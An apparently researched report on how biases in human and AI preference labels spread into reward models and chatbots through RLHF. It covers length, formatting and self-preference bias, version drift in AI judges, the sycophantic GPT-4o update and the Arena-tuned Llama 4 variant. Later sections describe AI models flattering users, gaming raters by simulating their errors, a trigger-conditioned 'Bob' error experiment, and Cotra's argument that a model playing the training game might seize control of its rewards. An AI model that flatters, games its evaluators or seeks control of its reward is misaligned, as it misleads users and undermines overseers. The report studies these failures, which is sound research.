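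Two people also judged 30 of the formatting pairs and chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average. GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, and the other four models between 73% and 97%. This is a small check, but it suggests that most of these models favour formatting more than people do, whereas GPT-4-Turbo in MultiPref favoured it only slightly more.

A panel of several models would therefore reduce some biases more than others. Averaged over these five models, the length score is about 0.18 and the formatting score about 0.53. Claude's bias against expanded answers offsets some of Llama's bias towards them, but no model offsets the shared bias towards formatting.

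Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured expanded answers and Gemini 3.8 Flash penalised padded ones, but the studies differed in more than the model version. Soumik used a minimal prompt, Lukassen and colleagues told the models to ignore length, and the added text also differed. Running both versions with the same prompt on the same pairs would show whether the model version explains the apparent reversal.

The form of the test also affects position bias. Soumik found almost none in any of the five models, including GPT-4o, while Lukassen and colleagues found a strong one in a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Soumik showed the models two identical answers and allowed ties, so a model with no preference could choose a tie. Lukassen and colleagues used different answers and required a choice.

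A preference for length also appears outside ordinary text. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which compares spoken dialogues, reports a length bias of 17.3% for AI judges and 12.9% for people. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that models judging answers about images were more vulnerable to wordiness than to order, and that their sensitivity to order varied widely.

### Preference for a model's own family

A model may also favour text that it or a related model wrote. If each company's model favours its own family, replacing Gemini with Claude as the labeller would shift the advantage from Gemini's answers to Claude's.

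The evidence that models favour their own or their family's answers is mixed. In *MM-JudgeBias*, models tended to give their own answers higher scores. When Soumik had models compare answers from Gemini and Claude, the models' preferences varied and did not consistently favour their own family. A model's own answers may be better than the others, so preferring them isn't necessarily a bias.

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) examines response style and the data used in later training as factors behind this self-preference. If style matters, removing the authors' names won't remove the bias, because the style remains visible.

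*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labels naming an answer's author can bias verdicts in either direction. Lukassen and colleagues attributed the worse answer to a strong recent model and the better one to an old, weak model. This changed 10% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts beyond chance and between 1% and 6% of the 2026 models' verdicts. Developers can avoid this effect by leaving names out.

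### What a new prompt changes

The simplest correction is to tell the model to ignore a feature, but this isn't reliable. Lukassen and colleagues told every model to disregard order and length, yet order still biased GPT-3.5 Turbo and all eight decision models, and the 2026 models still reacted to padding. They did not test a prompt without the instruction, so the instruction may still have reduced these biases.

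Soumik compared several other changes to the prompt.

| Change | Effect on bias | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on five criteria before the verdict | Not a consistent cure for length bias | Changed by −1.0 to +2.2 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning before the verdict | Formatting score fell from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude | Rose by 7.2 points for Claude, little for most others |
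| Both orders, with a tie if the verdicts differ | Formatting scores moved by at most 0.06 | Rose by 0.7 to 4.7 points |

None of the strategies reduced length bias in all the models.

Higher agreement with people doesn't show that a bias has shrunk. A prompt that combined all three changes raised Claude's agreement with human labels from 58.0% to 69.5%, while its formatting score rose from 0.68 to 0.73. The human labels contain biases too, so a labeller that shared those biases could score well on agreement.

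Swapping the order lowered accuracy for all five models, by up to 11 points, on a second set of pairs in which one answer was clearly better but the other had superficial appeal. When a model chose correctly in one order and wrongly in the other, the result was a tie, which was always wrong on these pairs.

Decision models avoid this problem because they return probabilities. If a model gives an answer 70% when it is shown first and 50% when it is shown second, the developer can use the average, 60%. Each answer appears once in each position, so averaging cancels out any general advantage of a position. Lukassen and colleagues found that averaging over both orders doubled the cost and changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 points.

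They also split the instructions into six questions, one per criterion, much as a rubric does. Averaged over all the tests, the share of verdicts that the cues changed fell from 11.8% to 7.7% for one decision model, Clef, and rose from 11.7% to 15.1% for another, Tev1. The same prompt change can therefore make one labeller less sensitive to the cues and another more sensitive.

### Agreement between models and with people

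Dsouza and Kovatchev also gave the material their students had judged to eight small models, the largest with eight billion parameters.

In their main method, they calculated each answer's perplexity, which measures how unexpected the words are to the model, instead of asking the models for a verdict. They treated the answer with lower perplexity as the preferred one, and a larger gap as a stronger preference.

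The models agreed with each other much more than the students did. Weighted kappa was above 0.8 for four of the five pairs of models and 0.75 for the fifth, compared with 0.43 between students. Three of the pairs consisted of a model and a further-trained version of itself, so some of this agreement is unsurprising. The other two consisted of models from different companies.

Models agreed moderately with people on which answer was better, though less than people agreed with each other. Models and people agreed poorly on how much better it was, so a developer who trains on graded labels would be relying on the part of an AI label that matches people least. The grades in this study are also somewhat arbitrary, because Dsouza and Kovatchev had to convert each model's perplexity gaps into five levels.

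The models also disagreed on different items than people did. The overlap between the two sets of items was below 0.07, compared with 0.25 between the students' two formats. Disagreement among AI labellers is therefore a poor guide to which questions people would disagree on.

Asking the models directly for a label worked less well. Three models' labels correlated with people's at only 0.2 to 0.25, and the smallest model's didn't correlate at all. Agreement in the perplexity test rose with model size, so much larger current models may match people better. But larger models' errors aren't necessarily independent. Lukassen and colleagues found that prompts that changed decision models' verdicts also tended to change those of the 2026 text-writing models, with a correlation of 0.95.

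### New versions under a familiar name

A developer may get different labels from the same prompt after a company updates its model. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) had two versions of Claude Opus rate the same research papers. With one prompt, Opus 4.6 accepted 95% and Opus 5.5 accepted 21%. No model's acceptance rate moved by more than 25 percentage points across several changes to the instructions and the surrounding software, but the gap between versions was always at least 43 points.

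Most of that gap would cancel out in preference labels, as a human rater's severity does. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found similar shifts in severity in all five updates it tested on essay scoring, and the direction of the shifts varied even within one model family. A developer therefore can't assume the next update will shift severity in the same direction as the last one.

Rankings are less sensitive to severity, but they also change between model versions. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) compared versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 released seven weeks apart. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.82 between repeated runs of the newer version and 0.66 between the two versions. About 18% of the selections for the top 30% changed between repeated runs and 27% changed between versions, so the new version accounted for only about nine percentage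 points of the change.

An update can also change the noise scale. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reran the same comparisons with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6. One version changed 5.2% of its verdicts and the other changed 14.7%, so switching from the steadier version to the noisier one would probably shrink every bias coefficient.

Keeping the same model name only partly protects against changes in the model. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) reports that, in spring 2026, OpenAI offered dated versions while Anthropic and Google did not, and warns that models may change without notice. But Anthropic states in its documentation that it does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing name.

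A model's behaviour may change even when its weights do not. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that, under the same model name, one component of bias halved while a related component stayed the same. A single overall score could have hidden this change. The model used extended reasoning in 59% of runs in June and in every run under a later configuration.

Suppose a labeller has a length coefficient of 0.4 before an update and −0.1 after it. A developer who pools equal numbers of labels from both periods would find a coefficient of about 0.15, which describes neither version. The policy has usually changed between the two periods too, so the developer might attribute the difference in labels to the policy's answers. *Who Drifted* (2026) develops a method for distinguishing changes in the labeller from changes in the policy, and tests it by switching to a smaller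 judge or giving the same judge a stricter prompt.

### Easier to learn or easier to correct

An AI labeller's biases may be easier for a policy to learn because they are more repeatable than a person's. The 2026 models in the study by Lukassen and colleagues gave the same verdict on a repeated prompt 91% to 98% of the time, and six of the eight decision models did so more than 99.7% of the time. People repeated 68% of their choices in the small study of personalised chatbots described earlier, though that study used different material.

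Using a single model also removes the variety of a human pool. Fifty people prefer different response lengths and their labels reflect the average, whereas one model applies the same preference to every pair. If the developer uses the model's probabilities as rewards, a bias can affect training without changing any verdicts. With several of the cues that Lukassen and colleagues tested, the typical decision model's probability moved by more than 10 percentage points on about a fifth of the prompts while its verdict stayed the same.

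On the other hand, developers can query an AI labeller as often as they like. Under the rule suggested earlier, confirming that a bias had stayed within 0.1 would take about 3,100 labels per version. At the prices Lukassen and colleagues report, those labels would cost between $1 and $23 with the 2026 text-writing models. Developers can also edit one feature at a time and rerun the same pairs after every update, without fatigue or memory of earlier choices affecting the labels.

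These tests can make a strong bias look like good judgement if the feature appears only on the worse answer. When Lukassen and colleagues added invented citations to worse answers, the typical decision model's accuracy rose from 66% to 81%, because it penalised the citations. When they added them to better answers, accuracy fell to 41%.

Detecting a bias is easier than removing it. Averaging judgements over both orders of the answers cancels a general preference for one position, but no prompt that Soumik tested removed the preference for formatting. Corrections during training can have side effects. When Lamparth and colleagues penalised long answers, the resulting policy wrote shorter ones but was more overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough evidence to show that it had removed one bias without strengthening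 another.

How much easy testing helps therefore depends on the bias. It helps most with position bias, because the correction follows directly from the test. Developers can also measure length and formatting biases easily, but they may not be able to remove them, and a correction fitted to one version of the labeller may be wrong for the next. If no one has thought to test for a bias, easy testing doesn't help, and the labeller's consistency makes the bias easier for a model trained on its labels to learn.

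## What reward models and policies learn from stable and shifting biases

Whether a shifting bias acts like noise in training depends on how many pools the labels come from. A short calculation shows why, and helps explain how a small bias in the labels can become a large one in a chatbot.

### Averaging over pools

Suppose pool k favours longer answers with a bias coefficient of b_k. Across all the pools a developer might hire, these coefficients have a mean of b, which is the stable part of the bias, and a standard deviation of τ, which measures the shifting part. If the developer picks K pools independently and trains one reward model on the same number of labels from each, the model's length coefficient will be roughly the average:

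b̄ = (b₁ + b₂ + … + b_K) / K

The stable part survives the averaging in full. The shifting parts partly cancel, leaving a typical size of τ/√K. Chance adds a further error of about 2/√n for a pool with n labels, so the variance of b̄ around b is about

τ²/K + 4/(Kn)

More labels from the same pools shrink only the second term.

Suppose pools have no preference for length on average (b = 0) but typically vary by 0.3 (τ = 0.3). The last column shows how often an answer one standard deviation longer than an otherwise equal one would win if the learned bias happened to favour length.

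| Pools | Labels per pool | Typical size of the learned bias | Longer answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.31 | 57.6% |
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.30 | 57.4% |
| 9 | 1,000 | 0.10 | 52.6% |
| 9 | 100,000 | 0.10 | 52.5% |

A thousand labels from each of nine pools leave a third of the bias that 100,000 labels from one pool do.

With only one pool, a bias coefficient of 0.3 could mean that every pool has this bias or that this one happens to. The labels look the same in both cases, so a reward model trained on a single batch learns a shifting bias as easily as a stable one. A shifting bias acts like noise only if the developer samples many pools.

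Nine pools can average out less bias than the formula suggests. If half of the labels come from one pool and the other eight share the rest equally, the typical bias is 0.16, the same as with fewer than four equally weighted pools. The formula also assumes that the pools' biases are uncorrelated. If the pools work for the same company under the same guidelines, and their biases have a correlation of 0.3, nine pools leave a typical bias of 0.18, and adding more pools would not bring it below 0.16.

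### When the prompt reveals the pool

A reward model takes both the prompt and the answer as input, so if a different pool labels each kind of prompt, the model can fit a separate bias for each kind. Averaging across pools then no longer reduces the bias. Suppose nine pools each label one language. The bias within each language will typically be 0.3, but the average over all nine will typically be only 0.1, so a developer who checked only the average would miss most of the bias.

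NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 has roughly this structure, since Translated's raters handled the languages other than English and Scale AI's raters handled the remaining tasks. A policy trained on such labels could learn to write longer answers in one language than in another because the raters differed. A developer could check for this by asking the trained model the same questions in several languages, and could prevent it by assigning prompts of each kind to pools at random, as far as the raters' skills allow.

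Whether an answer agrees with the user depends on the view expressed in the prompt. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* points out that raters can favour agreement on both sides of a debate, rewarding one answer when the user holds a view and the opposite answer when the user rejects it. Their preference for agreement would be stable, and a dataset with equal numbers of users on each side would still teach it. But someone who measured only which side the raters favoured might conclude that the bias shifts or doesn't exist.

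### From a biased score to a biased policy

Developers usually train the policy to get higher scores, while penalising it for moving away from the model it started from. With a penalty of strength λ, the ideal result is

P_new(y) ∝ P_old(y) · e^(r(y)/λ)

Here P_old(y) and P_new(y) are the probabilities of producing answer y before and after training, and r(y) is the answer's score. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use this formula to show that a bias that raises one answer's score by Δr relative to another's multiplies the odds of producing the first answer rather than the second by e^(Δr/λ).

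Suppose λ is 0.1 and two answers differ in length by one standard deviation. The typical bias from nine pools, 0.1, multiplies the odds of the longer answer by 2.7. The typical bias from one pool, 0.3, multiplies them by 20, so a threefold difference in the reward model's bias becomes about a sevenfold difference in the policy's odds. Real training often stops short of the ideal result, so these figures illustrate how the effect grows but don't predict its size.

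Repeated rounds widen the gap between the effects of stable and shifting biases. Suppose a developer hires a new pool for each round, trains a reward model only on that pool's labels, and starts each round from the previous policy. The exponents in the formula then add up across rounds. After 14 rounds, the number of collection stages for Llama 2, a stable bias of 0.3 would total 4.2. A shifting bias with τ = 0.3 would typically total about 1.1 (0.3 × √14), because some rounds would partly offset others.

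The developer could instead combine the labels from all 14 rounds and train once from the original model. The shifting bias would shrink to about 0.08, while the stable one would stay at 0.3. Keeping old labels therefore protects against shifting biases, but it also means training on answers that older models wrote.

A stable bias towards longer answers can still weaken as answers get longer. French voters cared much less about differences in length between answers that were already long, and reward models can behave similarly. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) fitted a curve to the relationship between length and score. Scores rose steeply with length for short answers, levelled off for longer ones, and in some cases fell slightly for the longest.

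### Length in early reward models

In the best-known demonstration of this amplification, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (*A Long Way to Go*, 2023) trained reward models on three kinds of labels, then trained seven-billion-parameter policies to maximise the reward models' scores. The labels for WebGPT, a question-answering project, came from people comparing answers. For technical questions from Stack Exchange, the labels depended on the number of upvotes. For the third dataset, RLCD, a language model had written better and worse answers on request, and the labels recorded which was which.

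| Labels | Pairs in which the longer answer was preferred | Average length before and after training, in tokens | Share of the gain in score unrelated to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 100 and 230 | 2% |
| Stack Exchange | 59.6% | 203 and 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 59 and 94 | 27% |

To calculate the last column, the researchers sorted answers into groups of similar length and measured how much scores rose within each group. For WebGPT, scores barely rose within groups, so almost all of the overall gain came from longer answers.

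All three sources favoured longer answers, and all three policies became wordier. But the size of the preference in the labels predicted the increase in length poorly. WebGPT had the weakest preference and the largest increase. The Stack Exchange policy's answers had less room to grow because they were already close to the maximum length.

For one pool, the averaging calculation gives a figure close to WebGPT's. With a length coefficient of 0.3 and a normal spread of length differences, the longer answer would win about 56% of all pairs. So an ordinary shifting bias learned from a single pool can be as strong as the preference in the WebGPT labels, which led to answers more than twice as long. But some of that preference may have been deserved.

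Singhal and colleagues also examined why the reward models depended so heavily on length. The WebGPT model predicted the human choice only 61.5% of the time, not much better than always picking the longer answer. Yet among eight answers to the same prompt, its scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with length. During training, the model made little progress on most pairs, and its confident predictions, right or wrong, mostly followed length. A reward model may therefore give length more weight than raters do, because length is easier to learn than quality. b̄ would then underestimate the learned bias.

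In another experiment, the researchers replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers for approaching a target length. On WebGPT's questions, a policy trained with this formula beat the original model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the policy trained on the reward model's scores. Language models simulating human raters judged the answers, and they may also have favoured longer ones. But the policy trained on length also beat a simpler method that produced longer answers by picking the longest of eight, so the judges' bias towards length can't explain the whole result.

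Removing the imbalance from the labels gave mixed results. The researchers discarded pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length. With Stack Exchange, the new policy wrote shorter answers than the original model, and the simulated raters preferred its answers to the standard policy's 57% of the time. With RLCD, the correlation between length and score fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. With WebGPT, the reward model became little better than chance.

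### Agreement with the user

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* describes the same process mathematically for agreement with false claims. Training makes agreement more common if the original model's answers that agree tend to score higher than its other answers. The size of the increase also depends on how often the original model already agrees.

Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake in 20% of its answers, and rater bias adds 0.3 to the score for agreeing. With λ at 0.1, the formula gives a new agreement rate of 83%. If the bias were 0.1, the new rate would be 40%. But if the model had initially agreed only once in a thousand answers, a bias of 0.3 would raise the rate to just 2%. A model that assigns high probability to the correct answer is therefore much less affected by the same rater bias.

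The paper then traces the higher score back to the labels. Under the Bradley–Terry model, whether the reward model favours agreement on average depends on the average log-odds that an agreeing answer beats a correcting one, rather than on the share of wins. Suppose agreement wins 60% of the time in nine-tenths of pairs, but only 1% of the time in the rest, where the mistake is dangerous. Agreement then wins 54% of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds are slightly negative, so the reward model will on average favour correction, because the raters' strong preference in the few dangerous cases outweighs their mild preference elsewhere.

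The researchers tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a response with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they had a model write 64 agreeing answers and 64 correcting ones, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on about 30–40% of prompts.

They then had a policy write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. On prompts where the reward model favoured agreement, considering more answers made the chosen one more likely to agree with the user's mistake. On the other prompts, it made the chosen one more likely to correct the mistake. The researchers had measured the reward model's preference on answers from a different model, so the prediction carried over from one model to another. A policy trained by reinforcement learning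 also agreed with users' mistakes more often than the model it started from.

The reward models also scored corrections above agreement on most prompts, so training doesn't have to make a chatbot more sycophantic. However, the researchers had told the model that wrote the answers whether to agree or correct, and the scores might differ for answers it would give without that instruction.

The paper suggests that the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers. A rater who shares a user's misconception will favour answers that agree with it, and a rater who wrote the prompt always shares the user's misconceptions. The researchers did not test this conjecture, but if it is right, changing who writes the prompts could change a dataset's bias even if the raters stayed the same.

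### When a correction moves the bias

Developers who find a bias in a reward model often subtract it from the scores. Lamparth and colleagues tested the simplest version of this correction with a small Llama model, subtracting a penalty for every 100 tokens. As they raised the penalty from zero to its maximum, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41.

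Training without the penalty had left confidence and trivia accuracy about where they started, so the penalty caused the change. The penalty probably reduced hedging, which helps explain the change. Hedges add words, so a model trained to be brief tends to drop them, and reward models often score unhedged answers higher. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change, and sycophancy did not change by a statistically significant amount. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have considered the correction a success.

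Lamparth and colleagues give a general proof that a successful bias correction, one that moves the bias elsewhere and one that damages quality can all look identical on a fixed set of test answers, even to someone who knows the true quality of every answer. The differences appear only in the policy's answers after training, because training can push the policy toward kinds of high-scoring answers that the test set doesn't cover.

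They also tested an existing method that adjusts scores for length. Across pooled answers to different prompts, it reduced the average size of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter ones, three of them more strongly than they had favoured longer ones before. The pooled figure was misleading because a policy chooses between answers to the same prompt.

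A shifting bias makes such corrections harder. Suppose a developer measures a length coefficient of 0.3 in one pool and subtracts it from a reward model trained on nine pools whose average coefficient is 0.1. The corrected model will favour short answers by 0.2, twice the original bias in the opposite direction. Similarly, in Lamparth and colleagues' theory, the same kind of correction can succeed or fail depending on the labels used to estimate it. They also warn that each round of correction can move a bias to another feature, which the next round then has to correct.

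### The sycophantic version of GPT-4o

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days after completing the release. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The company believes that this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check."

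In the terms used here, OpenAI changed the mix of pools. Such a change can reverse a bias without any rater changing their mind. Suppose the primary signal has a coefficient of −0.1 for agreement and user ratings have one of +0.3. If user ratings make up 10% of the combined reward, the overall coefficient is −0.06 and training discourages agreement. At 25%, the two cancel, and at 50% the coefficient is +0.10. OpenAI has not published the real weights or coefficients.

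Collecting more ratings does not correct bias, because it reduces only random error. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem. The people who rate ChatGPT's answers have usually written the prompts too, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* predicts the strongest bias in that situation. In its first statement, OpenAI also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. A user can enjoy a flattering answer and later regret following it, but the rating records only the first reaction.

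OpenAI's tests before the release did not stop the sycophantic update. A small group of users tried it and seemed to like it, but this was weak evidence of quality, because people who reward agreement when rating answers will probably also reward it when testing a model. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions. Its release process had no specific test for sycophancy.

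The case doesn't isolate the effect of user ratings, because OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment. Still, the case shows that a company can add a new source of feedback with a known tendency and miss the combined effect of its changes.

### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

In the same month, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick with public weights and entered an experimental version in Chatbot Arena, where it reached second place. The website's operator later said that Meta should have made clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The operator also released more than 2,000 of the model's contests.

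Findeis and colleagues gave the public version the same prompts as the Arena version and compared the answers. They used the strength metric for the comparison, where positive values indicate traits that the Arena version showed more.

| Trait | Strength in the Arena version, compared with the public one |
|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.97 |
| More bold and italics | 0.96 |
| More enthusiastic | 0.95 |
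| More engagement with the user | 0.95 |
| More formal language | −0.37 |
| More concise | −0.75 |

A strength of 0.97 means that the Arena version gave the more verbose answer in at least 97% of cases. The website's visitors also favoured verbosity, but with a strength of only 0.16. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) also describes longer and more formatted answers, with frequent emoticons.

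How Meta produced the Arena version is unclear, so the match with visitors' tastes doesn't prove that Meta trained it on their votes. Developers can also adapt to a pool by choosing among finished models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Meta tested 27 private variants on the website before the Llama 4 release. If several variants are equally good but differ in style, picking the one with the most votes favours the style that visitors like. The paper also estimates that access to the website's data can produce relative gains of up to 112% on a test made from similar prompts.

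The figure for formal language suggests a limit to this strategy. Every group of raters in MultiPref favoured more formal language, but the Arena version was much less formal than the public one. A model adapted to one pool can also do well with other pools that share its biases, such as a preference for length, but do worse where tastes differ. *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* includes a social media post that ranked the public version 32nd on Arena. That ranking covers only Arena's voters, and the two versions may have differed in more than style.

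### Models that predict their raters

Consistent rater errors also feature in an argument about much more capable models. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Christiano, Cotra and Xu imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault, and a program called the reporter that answers questions about what the system knows. Developers train the reporter on questions that people can judge from camera footage. The reporter could turn out to be a direct translator, which reports what the system knows, or a human simulator, which answers with what a person watching the footage would believe.

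The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers whenever people judge correctly. If thieves steal the diamond and fool the camera, the direct translator reports the theft, raters mark the report as wrong, and the human simulator gets the better score. Training on such labels therefore favours the simulator, or at best does not distinguish between them.

Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, applies similar reasoning to models trained with human feedback. A model that always did what its developers intended would lose reward whenever raters mistakenly preferred something else, so it would score lower than a model that worked out what raters would reward and did that. Cotra calls this "playing the training game", and fears that a sufficiently capable model of this kind might eventually seize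 control of how its rewards are assigned.

The averaging calculation helps show how much training would favour a reward model that predicts its raters, including their bias towards length, over one that scores quality alone. If that bias, b̄, is small, including it improves the log-likelihood by about b̄²/8 per label. The table gives the typical total improvement for 100,000 labels.

| Source of labels | Stable bias of 0.3 | Shifting bias with τ = 0.3 |
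|---|---|---|
| One pool | 1,125 | 1,125 |
| Nine pools, prompts mixed at random | 1,125 | 125 |
| Nine pools, recognisable from the prompt | 1,125 | 1,125 |

Modelling a stable bias gives the same advantage in every row. Mixing nine pools cuts the advantage of modelling a shifting bias to a ninth, unless the model can recognise the pool. The remaining gain of 125 is far more than chance would produce, so a reward model could learn even the shifting bias with this many labels.

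The calculation therefore supports the claim that training rewards a model for predicting its raters when their errors are consistent. It gives less support to the claim that the model would become a human simulator, with a general model of what people believe. A reward model that adds points for length predicts its raters better than one that doesn't, but it has only learned a shortcut. A general model of people's beliefs might become worthwhile if raters made many kinds of error, because it could replace a long list of shortcuts, but the reward model would also have to be capable enough to work out those beliefs.

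The argument is strongest for errors that all people share. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive answers, and a pool that knew the subject better would help. If a model's answers were too hard for anyone to check, every pool might make the same mistakes, and τ would be close to zero.

### Experiments with weak supervisors

Researchers can't yet observe people supervising models far beyond human ability, so they have studied weak models supervising stronger ones. Burns and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, had small language models label data and trained much larger ones on the labels. The larger models usually became more accurate than their supervisors, whose errors they would have copied if they had simply learned to predict the labels. With an extra training term that let the larger model disagree confidently with its supervisor, GPT-4 trained on labels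 from a GPT-2-level model came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks.

These results are evidence against the simple argument that a student learns every consistent error its supervisor makes. But the improvement was much smaller when students had to predict human preferences between chatbot answers, as a reward model does. Students also sometimes became less accurate with further training, as they began to fit their supervisors' errors.

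In a simplified experiment, Burns and colleagues simulated different kinds of supervisor error. Students learned to do much better than their labels when the errors were random, but they reproduced errors that followed a pattern they could easily represent. This fits the calculation, since random errors resemble a shifting bias averaged over many pools and patterned errors resemble a stable one. Burns and colleagues warn that future models may be able to imitate human errors more easily than today's strong models imitate the errors of weak models, which would make their main results too optimistic.

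In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to make systematic errors only when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. The models learned to do this, so a cue in the prompt can control whether a model repeats a particular set of errors. A prompt's language or subject could act as such a cue if it identified the annotator pool. The researchers could often still recover the correct answer from the models' internal activity, which shows that a model that has learned to reproduce a supervisor's errors doesn't necessarily lose the knowledge needed to correct them. But the errors in these experiments were simple, and the researchers knew what they were.

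### Replies to the argument

Developers can reduce shifting biases by hiring more varied pools of raters and mixing their prompts, but the benefit grows slowly. Halving the typical bias left by nine pools would take 36 pools, each with its own recruitment and guidelines. If raters who judge answers to their own prompts are more biased towards agreement, as conjectured, having different people write the prompts might also reduce that bias. Neither measure removes an error that all raters share.

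Audits can find shared errors if they use a standard of quality from outside the pools. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a corrected reward model with at least two different starting models, and measuring the length, confidence and sycophancy of the answers after training. Even then, they say, an audit can rule out only changes in the features it measures. OpenAI has said that it will add sycophancy tests to its release process and may block a release because of a model's behaviour, even if users like it. Such an audit would probably have caught the sycophancy in the GPT-4o update, because it was already a known risk, but it offers less protection against errors that nobody has thought to measure.

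When developers can reliably detect a bias, they can correct it more precisely. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* derives the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing it, and applies this penalty only where the user is wrong. The method needs a program that recognises agreement, which can be implicit or depend on what an answer leaves out. A policy could learn to exploit that program's errors as it exploits the raters'.

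Verifiable rewards avoid preference labels. A developer can reward code for passing tests, or a proof for satisfying a checker, so no rater's taste for length or confidence affects the result. If such a reward still favours bad answers, the test is at fault, and the developer can often fix it without changing how people judge. But many questions that people ask chatbots, such as whether they were right in a quarrel or how to word a difficult letter, have no test that a program could run. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* also presents its results as support for replacing human labels with explicit rules or supervision by AI models, but a developer who relies on one AI labeller has a single annotator pool, however many labels it produces.
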